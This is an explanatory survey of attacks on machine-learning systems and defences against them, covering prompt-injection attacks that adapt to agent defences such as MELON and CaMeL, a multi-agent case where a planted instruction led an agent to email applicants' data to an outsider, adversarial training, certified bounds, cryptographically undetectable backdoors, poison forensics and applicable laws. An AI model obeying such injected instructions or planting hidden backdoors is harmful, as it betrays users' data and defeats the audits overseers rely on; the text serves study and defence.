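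The attack on MELON shows how an attacker can adapt to a defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked. Once the attacker had the details, the search added a note telling any system summarising the file to disregard the malicious instructions. The second run then didn't make the malicious tool call, and the success rate rose to 95%.

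These were demanding tests. The attackers had large computing budgets, and the search could see each classifier's confidence score, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant could not. On a subset of the tasks the contestants beat every defence, compared with 69% for the search, but that pools the efforts of hundreds of people. The benchmarks also varied, so the figures can't rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers. (Five of the researchers had helped to design CaMeL, a different kind of defence, which was not among the 12.)

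Shi and colleagues had found the same problem in a commercial model a few months earlier. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on injection attacks paired with safe responses. The researchers then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed on Gemini 2.0, and the success rate was 18%, down from 92% on the older model. But they also developed fresh attacks on Gemini 2.5 itself, with the aim of stealing a passport number:

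| How the attacker improves the injected text | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A model explores many rewordings, guided by how close each comes to success | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| One model rewrites it and another criticises it | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| A program adds random tokens | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Training worked well against gibberish attacks but much less well against attacks in plain language. The strongest attack remained nearly as effective on the calendar tool, which Google had left out of the training examples. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the fresh attacks.

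Ending the prompt with a warning not to reveal private information cut the 94.6% to 6.2%. But users sometimes want an assistant to share private details with someone they trust. The warning is also fairly similar to prompt sandwiching, which a stronger search later defeated, so the 6.2% may be low partly because the attack was limited.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds the attacker into the training procedure. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss after an attacker has changed each example as harmfully as the rules allow:

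$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i+\eta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is the evasion problem from earlier, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. An attacker who can change every feature by $\epsilon$ can lower the score of an attack by $\epsilon\sum_j |w_j|$, where $w_j$ is the weight on feature $j$. In the earlier example, with 10,000 features, weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the attacker could lower a score of 3 by 10. Training against this attacker therefore favours small weights. If the classifier kept only 500 of those features, the attacker could lower the score by at most 0.5, but dropping features can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

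Deep networks have no such formula, so the developer runs an attack such as projected gradient descent on every batch of examples. With ten attack steps, each training update takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one. Weaker attacks need less computation but can mislead the developer about how robust the model is. Papernot describes models that learned to give uninformative gradients, so the attack used in training failed on them, but adversarial examples computed on another model still worked.

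Recent defenses for image classifiers have had moderate success. The robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison still misclassified more than half of the photographs under attack, and they were also less accurate than standard models on unaltered ones.

Many defences for language models use the same idea but train on a fixed set of attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, the only training that has produced meaningful robustness searches for new attacks during training, and even then the model is robust only against the kind of attack searched for. OpenAI's GPT-Red, which trained alongside the models it attacked, comes closer to the formula, but it covers only the attacks it can find, while the formula requires the worst one.

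### Certified bounds

Randomised smoothing gives a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a classifier's answer. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the classifier gives the winning answer with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, that answer cannot change while the total change to the input is smaller than

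$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The proof works because moving the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and two clouds with nearby centres overlap heavily. In the worst case, a shift of length $d$ reduces the winning probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d < R$.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. The radius limits the length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, each from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly, alters each value by 0.0017, less than half the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Attacks in research papers often change every value by up to 8/255, which can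 produce a change of length 12.2, or 19 times the certified radius.

More noise would enlarge the radius if $p$ stayed the same, but a noisier image is harder to classify. The developer also has to estimate $p$ by sampling. Even if the model classified 1,000 noisy copies the same way, the developer could be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is above 99.3%, which limits the radius to about 1.23.

The certificate, like differential privacy and the PGM-index's worst-case bound, holds against attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it guarantees only one narrow property.

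Neither adversarial training nor smoothing transfers easily to language models. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that both depend on a limit to what the attacker may change. Someone planting a prompt injection can write anything. For jailbreaks, there is also no formula for what counts as a harmful answer, so developers often use another model as the judge, and attackers may be able to fool that model too.

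### Old principles for the surrounding system

If nobody can guarantee that a model will resist attack, the system around it has to limit the damage. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed principles for secure computer systems in the 1970s, and in 2018 Papernot examined what each would mean for machine learning.

*Fail-safe defaults* means refusing access unless there is a reason to allow it. A classifier could withhold low-confidence answers, but an attacker can often craft an input that raises the confidence. Papernot prefers to check whether the training data supports the answer. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors finds the training examples that the network represents most similarly to the new input, and treats the answer as doubtful if their labels disagree. Making any such check stricter also rejects more legitimate inputs.

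The principle also applies to models that keep learning. The developer can train a candidate model on each new batch of data, test it on examples set aside for the purpose, and discard the batch if performance changes too much. A poisoner then has to work gradually, though the test would probably miss a backdoor.

*Least privilege* means that each part of a system has only the permissions its job requires. Papernot suggests cutting off a system's access to its training data once training ends. Another option is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server run a model on data that the server can't read. The principle is simpler to apply to agents. For example, an assistant that only summarises email doesn't need permission to send any.

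*Complete mediation* means checking every access. For a learned component, that includes checking who may query the model and where its training data came from. Checking identities achieves little for search engines and spam filters, because they accept input from almost anyone. Papernot instead proposes running the model in isolation and examining the input and output together before releasing the answer. An agent's tool calls are easier to check, because each one is an explicit request to ordinary software.

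Some of the other principles concern how to divide work between models. An operator could send strangers' queries to a robust but slow model and trusted users' queries to an ordinary one, or combine models trained on separate data so that no single poisoned source determines the output. Papernot also observes that whoever commits first is at a disadvantage, and the developer usually commits first by releasing a defence.

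Stacking several safeguards is common advice, but it tends to help less than simple multiplication suggests. If two safeguards let through fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of attacks, both fail on a fraction

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. Two filters that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if they failed independently, but 5.5% if the correlation were 0.5. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks on small, older models and found that their failures were not independent, largely because some harmful requests are easier to get past any safeguard. One classifier cut attack success from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget got through 19% of the time. The full stack also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, when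 separate measurements had suggested 60%.

### Keeping outside text from choosing the actions

A parameterised query stops SQL injection because its gap can hold only a value. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, does something similar for agents. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of an agent that has to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting:

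1. A privileged model sees the user's request but not the channel. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the channel's messages.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
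5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy.

An instruction in the channel to delete files has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files. A message could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. A policy against sending to addresses from untrusted sources would prevent the program from sending anything there, but it would also block the legitimate request, since Bob's real address comes from the same channel.

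That conflict causes serious problems in practice. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL and their own design, Randori, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. Randori lets the privileged model approve particular uses of outside data before it receives any. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design of the same name, tests CaMeL on all of AgentDojo.

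| Test | Design | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, with GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Banking, with GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Banking, with GPT-5.2 | Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| All of AgentDojo | CaMeL | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| All of AgentDojo | SecureClaw | 59 of 97 | Few, but more than CaMeL |

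Turning on the policies nearly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed and stopped only one more attack. The policies are probably more useful than this result suggests, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and about two-thirds of the banking attacks needed an action that the user's task would never include. The last two rows come from a competitor that had to adapt CaMeL's software to run the test, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

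In both attacks that beat Randori, the user asked the agent to pay a bill as instructed in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No rule about where data comes from can prevent this without forbidding the task, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file's instructions. Garby and colleagues note that other designs of this kind, including CaMeL, have failed on similar cases.

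CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, set up three CaMeL agents and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had planted a malicious instruction. The coordinating agent pasted a summary of the records into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent then added a step to its own plan and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

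The remedy splits each request between agents into an instruction and a separate set of values, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the split. These averages cover five models, and one of them, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The attacks are therefore too weak to test the newest models, but the argument for the split doesn't depend on how an attacker words the instruction.

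Stronger models also lose less from these restrictions. On a second benchmark, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests with policies off, so turning them on would lower task completion further.

The interpreter itself can have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a step that depends on a secret changes it. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable is never changed or marked, so a later step can output "rich" and reveal that the balance is high. An outsider doesn't write the program, so exploiting this would also require a careless or compromised planning model. Randori's interpreter has a machine-checked proof that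 rules out such leaks.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, their system can reject a plan that has no approval step before the plan calls any tools, then ask the model to repair it.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they have to look at untrusted content to know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL for such agents that used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Fake cookie banners and altered pixels could still mislead the model that reads the screen, even when two models checked what was on it.

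The loss of usefulness is partly deliberate. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends a paper by 11 researchers whose designs all prevent an agent from "solving arbitrary tasks". That restriction is reasonable for a company that wants an agent to process invoices, but it suits a general assistant less well, since people use one because they don't know in advance what they will ask.

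### Why a learned flaw is harder to patch

A programmer can fix an SQL injection flaw by rewriting the line that builds the query. The fix covers every input that reaches that line, including ones nobody has tried, and a colleague can confirm this by reading the code. But when a model follows instructions in a malicious email, there is no faulty line to rewrite. The parameters that produced the mistake also produce the model's useful answers, so the developer has to retrain the model on examples of the right behaviour and hope that this behaviour generalises to other inputs.

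As the tests on Gemini 2.5 showed, retraining that stops old attacks may do little against new ones. Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the flaw, so the developer has to test the whole model again. Customers who fine-tuned the old model have to fine-tune the new one too.

It is also hard to confirm that a flaw is gone. Rando and colleagues cite studies in which models still contained information that they no longer produced when asked. Removal is even harder to confirm for backdoors, because the developer may not know the trigger. Papernot thought in 2018 that defenders had the advantage against backdoors, since they can alter a model after the attacker has finished with it. Later experiments give this view mixed support, since the same kind of training on clean data deactivated one backdoor but left another almost untouched.

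Developers can quickly block a known attack with a filter, but a filter that is itself a model has the same weakness as the model it protects. It is often easier to patch the ordinary software around the model, such as the link filter that failed in the EchoLeak attack.

### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacking and defending language models may be heading for another decade without meaningful progress. Researchers have still not solved the much simpler problem of small changes to images that fool a classifier, and language models make the problem harder. Attackers are not limited to small changes, whether an attack succeeded is a matter of judgement, and companies change their models without notice, so outsiders can't reproduce one another's results.

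There is good evidence that resistance to known attacks has improved. Anthropic reports that resistance to prompt injection was among the largest safety gains between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 tries on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. But progress isn't always steady. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, so failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat also warns against comparing such scores with Anthropic's, because they come from different attackers and tasks.

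Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but claim that the worst case has barely improved. Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 supports this claim, because most attempts against the model without safeguards succeeded once Anthropic used a stronger attacker. Average robustness is still useful to an operator whose attackers are mostly careless, as many seem to be, but it is much less reassuring if a single successful attack could empty a bank account.

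Better measurement is possible. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their results every quarter through new competitions, because fixed benchmarks soon become too easy. They also share their full data with the British and American government institutes, which partly addresses the complaint about reproducibility.

The pessimism seems overdone for prompt injection. The defences that Rando and colleagues list all train a model, filter its inputs and outputs, or scramble its input, while designs like CaMeL do none of these. They also recommend working on narrow problems with exact definitions. One such problem is whether outside text can add a step to an agent's plan, and researchers can now prove answers to it that hold however easily the model is fooled. It is hard to see an equivalent for jailbreaks, because the harm is in the answer itself and ordinary code has no later action to block.

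## Who can be held responsible when a learned component is attacked?

No defence stops every attack, so some victims will want to hold someone responsible. To do that, a victim has to detect the attack, trace it to whoever caused it, and then identify a duty that this person or company failed to meet. A bank might notice fraud without learning who tampered with its software, or might identify the culprit and find that no law covers the loss. Detection can be the hardest step, because cryptographers have designed backdoors that no feasible inspection of a model would reveal.

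### A bank outsources its loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on held-out past applications, and Snoogle would have difficulty cheating on that test. But Snoogle could also plant a backdoor that gets any application approved after a very slight change, for instance to the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell rejected customers a "profile-cleaning" service.

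Backdoors from poisoned data need altered training examples, but Snoogle needs none. Its backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any application $x$ into a very similar one, $x'$, that gets the opposite decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained classifier. ("Efficient" rules out methods such as trying every possible key, which would take far too long.)

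Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction uses digital signatures. Only someone with the secret signing key can feasibly produce a valid signature for any message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Snoogle adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part, made up of digits that hardly matter, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's decision.

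An ordinary application almost never contains a valid signature by chance, so the bank's tests show only the original classifier's behaviour. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the two versions differ. Seeing other customers' altered applications doesn't help either.

This construction is black-box undetectable, meaning that an auditor who can only submit applications and read the decisions cannot detect it. An auditor who opens the model may find the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. The signature must also fit in the input. In one common scheme it takes 512 bits, which would fit easily in a photograph but not in a short loan form. A ten-bit checksum would fit, but about one ordinary application in 1,024 would then trigger the backdoor by accident. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tested the signature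 method on image classifiers and found that it worked but needed a lot of extra computation to handle the signatures.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction is white-box undetectable, so it defeats even an auditor who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a method called Random Fourier Features, which produces classifiers of the form

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

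A positive sum means "approve" and a negative sum means "reject". The expression $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ multiplies each number in the application by the corresponding number in the list $g_i$ and adds the products. The trainer draws the lists $g_i$ from a bell curve and the offsets $b_i$ at random. Training sets only the weights $w_i$.

Snoogle picks a secret key $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an application then shifts every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign. If the terms were −0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, their sum would change from −0.4 to 0.4, and a rejection would become an approval.

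The tampered lists look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling the two apart is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot feasibly solve these problems. Snoogle can therefore run exactly the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still plant the backdoor.

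Doing so takes no special equipment. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the core of the construction with two standard Python libraries. They ran statistical tests and found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored models. Such tests can't prove that no difference exists, but they make the attack harder to dismiss as purely theoretical.

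A practical weakness of the construction is that its key is the difference between an altered application and the original, so anyone who sees both can alter any other application. The signature method doesn't have this problem.

### Why this is bad for accountability

Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability" when one party trains a model for another. Clients currently rely on inspecting what the trainer delivers. If clean and backdoored models look the same, inspection can neither expose a dishonest trainer nor clear an honest one who is falsely accused. The same problem affects certificates of robustness, because a model in which every input has an adversarial example can look identical to a model with no adversarial examples.

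The bank could try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Training the model a little further may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rewrite any neural network so that it computes the same function and further gradient descent doesn't change it. Randomised smoothing works better, as long as the backdoor's changes to the input are smaller than the added noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

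These proofs concern only the inspection of a finished model, so they do not rule out evidence from a confession, a suspicious payment for profile cleaning, or records of the training.

### Backdoors that hide from unlimited computing power

An auditor with unlimited computing power could find Snoogle's key by trying every possibility. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a backdoor that can withstand even that. The honest and backdoored training procedures produce nearly the same probability distribution of models, so no test of any kind can reliably separate them. The proof covers deep networks, but only those that meet three conditions:

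- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $A$ of random numbers from a bell curve. The matrix has fewer rows ($m$) than columns ($n$), and training never changes it.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink the differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The trainer picks a secret list $z$ of $n$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and draws each row of $A$ at random from those whose product with $z$ is almost zero. Then $A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$, so the model gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x+z$.

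This is the opposite of the loan backdoor, because a change to the input leaves the output almost the same. It might make an image-comparison system treat two different images as a match, but it would not let Snoogle approve any loan it liked.

The theorem limits an auditor's advantage, the gap between how often a test flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is 1% if $n$ is 10,000 times $m$. But Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, used $m = 256$ and $n = 784$, which gives about 57%. They left the exact limit for such sizes to future work, but the theorem probably guarantees very little at those sizes.

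In further tests on a single layer with $n = 100$ and $m = 10$, multiplying the matrix by the secret list gave a result of size about $10^{-10}$, while the best search without the secret reached only 0.03. This gives the trainer a large advantage, but the statistical guarantee no longer holds with numbers this small. Bogdanov and colleagues still think it plausible that no efficient test could find the difference.

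The same trick can prove who trained a model. The trainer reveals $z$, and anyone can run the model on two inputs, $z$ and a list of zeros, and check that the outputs nearly match. Nobody else could feasibly have found such a list. This proof works only once, because anyone who has seen $z$ could then make the same claim. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker without disclosing the secret, would let the trainer repeat it. A company could use this to show that a stolen model is its own. A defrauded bank would gain little, because a guilty trainer could keep $z$ secret.

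### Do these results apply to models in use?

Few commercial models have a random layer that training never changes, so the two white-box constructions mostly don't apply to them. The signature method works on any model, but it is hidden only from auditors who can't inspect the model's internals. Many customers can't, including any bank that sends applications to a model on the trainer's servers.

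*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack closer to ordinary practice, which plants backdoors in image classifiers that are already trained. The attack adds a faint pattern to some of the parameters and covers it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the type of network. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points across the datasets tested. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12, where zero means no better than guessing.

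Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with the same kind of noise added, not with the original. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair detector must accept the noisy clean model because it makes the same decisions as the original. But a cautious buyer doesn't have to be fair and could refuse any model whose parameters seem to contain added noise.

The theory is further from practice for language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work that hides backdoors by obfuscation, which uses cryptography to scramble a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, and even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled circuits. Another method plants a backdoor that nobody can feasibly trigger without the key, but an auditor with the model's parameters might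 still notice it.

### Did the November 2026 quantum result break the assumptions?

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. The two white-box constructions that use lattices rely on problems about unstructured lattices, which lack that regularity. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices and finds that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for their security. The backdoor by Choudhary and colleagues relies on a statistical problem unrelated to lattices.

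A signature backdoor could use a structured-lattice scheme or equally another kind. The new attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the current US standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

A future attack on unstructured lattices could let auditors detect Snoogle's tampered random numbers. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would remain just as hard to detect, because its undetectability doesn't depend on any assumption about lattices. The only change would be that people other than the trainer could use it, so it would no longer prove who trained the model.

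### Keeping records from which to trace an attack

If inspecting the model isn't enough, investigators need evidence from its training and use. Compromise recording means keeping reliable records that show when an attack has succeeded. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles because good records can sometimes replace elaborate prevention. Papernot considers it especially difficult for machine learning, because researchers don't understand well how particular training examples lead to particular answers.

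Designers of an audit system have to choose what to log and how to analyse it. In Papernot's working example, which comes from privacy, a training method splits sensitive data among many models, has them vote on each answer and logs the votes. A separate program then calculates how much of the agreed privacy budget the answers used. Security has no definition as exact as differential privacy, so Papernot could only suggest signs to look for, such as a burst of queries that closely match training records, which may indicate membership inference. In 2018 it was unclear how to tell an attacker copying a model from an ordinary heavy user.

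Attackers will also try to alter the logs. Protecting them is an ordinary security problem, and engineers can use a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous one, and an outsider holds the latest hash, nobody can change past entries without being detected.

In the loan example, the bank would need to log every application in full. If it rounded the amounts before storing them, it could destroy the digits that held the trigger. Full logs might also expose the white-box backdoor. Suppose several customers were rejected, bought profile cleaning and applied again with tiny changes. The difference between the two applications would be the same for every customer, and that difference is the key. The bank could then subtract the key from other approved applications and see which decisions reversed. But this wouldn't prove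 that Snoogle planted the backdoor. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, an attacker without the key can efficiently find even more effective changes to a model of this type, so someone else may have altered the applications.

### Tracing poisoned data to its source

Investigators have more evidence when the attack came through the training data. *Poison Forensics*, a method published in 2022 by Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, starts from one input that the attacker got the model to misclassify. It groups the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then tests whether the attack would still work if a group's influence were removed from the model. If it would, the method rules that group out. Repeating this leaves the examples responsible for the attack.

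The method was tested on six kinds of poisoning against image and malware classifiers. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. If 1,000 of a bank's training records were poisoned, those rates would mean finding 968 of them and wrongly flagging about 16 others. That is accurate enough to be useful evidence, although the models tested were much smaller than today's language models.

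The method needs the complete training set and an example of a successful attack, so it can't help before someone notices the damage. It can't find a backdoor that came from tampered random numbers, because no training record caused it. It also identifies records rather than people, so the bank still has to know which supplier provided each record. That supplier may itself be a victim, for instance if it copied a public source that someone else had altered.

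### Proving that training went as agreed

A client could instead ask the trainer to prove that it ran the agreed procedure. Researchers have tried several methods, which vary widely in the resources they require.

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues, including Papernot, proposed that the trainer save regular snapshots of the model. A checker then repeats only some of the steps between them, which takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. But other researchers later showed how to forge a convincing set of snapshots with much less computation than honest training requires.

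Repeating the whole training run is harder to cheat, but it at least doubles the computation. Different processors also round numbers differently, so two honest runs can produce different models. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh controlled the rounding well enough to reproduce training exactly on three types of graphics processor. They did this for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

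A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the trainer keep the data and the model secret. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built one called Kaizen, also in 2024. For an image network with 10 million parameters, checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took 15 minutes for each training step. A run of 10,000 steps would need about 104 days of proving. At that speed, proving the training of a small loan classifier might be manageable, but a large language model would take far too long.

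None of these methods stops Snoogle's white-box backdoor unless it also covers the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply these numbers, the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. In the simplest joint version, the bank and Snoogle each commit to a secret number before seeing the other's, then combine the two into the starting point for all the random draws.

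A trainer who follows the procedure on poisoned data will also pass the check. Goldwasser and colleagues found no good solution for clients who hire a trainer for its expertise, because the trainer then chooses the procedure.

### Which laws apply in December 2026?

Evidence of who tampered with a model matters most if somebody had a legal duty to prevent the attack, report it or pay for the damage. For a bank in the European Union, several laws could apply, with start dates spread over almost three years.

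| Law | Main duty | Applies from | Who it could bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Manage and report serious computer incidents, including those at suppliers | January 2025 | The bank |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting | 11 September 2026 | The trainer, if it sells software |
| New Product Liability Directive | Compensate people for certain harms from defective products | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | The trainer, or a company that builds the model into its own product |
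| AI Act, Article 15 | Make high-risk systems resistant to attack | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | The bank or the trainer |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | Design and maintain secure products | 11 December 2027 | The trainer, if it sells software |

The AI Act treats software that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour. It specifically covers data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Companies must take measures against these "where appropriate", so a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that a company violated the Act.

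These requirements were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so a bank has no official benchmark for how much protection against poisoning is enough. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment did not postpone duties already in force, such as those for general-purpose models.

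Article 15 binds the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A bank that commissions a classifier for its own use is probably the provider, even if it did none of the training. If it buys a finished product under the trainer's brand, the trainer is the provider and the bank has lighter duties, such as monitoring the system and keeping its logs. The amended text marked up by Osborne Clarke (2026) covers providers wherever they are based.

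The minimum period for keeping logs is generally six months. That is short for a loan classifier, because a borrower who got a loan through a backdoor might not default for years.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that companies sell in the EU. The manufacturer must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The Act may not apply if the company that trained a model keeps it on its own servers and sells only access to it. The Act probably doesn't cover a dataset sold by itself either, because a dataset isn't software.

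Under the new Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable without being at fault. Its liability stays the same even if an outsider's attack contributed to the damage. The Directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so neither the bank's bad debts nor a customer's refused loan would qualify.

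If a backdoor in a medical device injured someone, the Directive would matter much more, and the manufacturer could use the backdoor's undetectability as a defence. In most cases, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. An honest company that bought a model with an undetectable backdoor would have an unusually strong case for this defence. The injured person could reply that the company should have controlled the random numbers or demanded proof of training. No such case has yet reached a court.

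American state laws on AI incidents mostly target the largest developers. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws would cover a company that trained a small loan classifier.

New York's older cybersecurity rules for financial companies are more relevant. A bank with a state licence must report serious incidents within 72 hours, including those at its suppliers, and must keep for at least three years the records it needs to detect and respond to attacks. The largest companies also need independent audits. But an audit is weak evidence about the model if the trainer can show the auditor a different model from the one it delivered.

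Reporting deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident or determines that one has occurred. An undetected backdoor therefore triggers no report, and a company that keeps poor records may never learn enough to have to file one.

### One poisoned classifier and three companies

Suppose that in December 2026 a European bank finds that its classifier approves every loan application for an amount ending in 37, which has lost the bank €5 million. The bank bought the training records from a data supplier and hired a trainer to build the model. It can't rely on Article 15 of the AI Act, which doesn't apply yet, or on the Product Liability Directive, which doesn't cover this kind of loss. If the incident is serious enough, the bank has to report it to its financial regulator. It can't pass its regulatory duties to the trainer, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act keeps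 a bank fully responsible for services it outsources.

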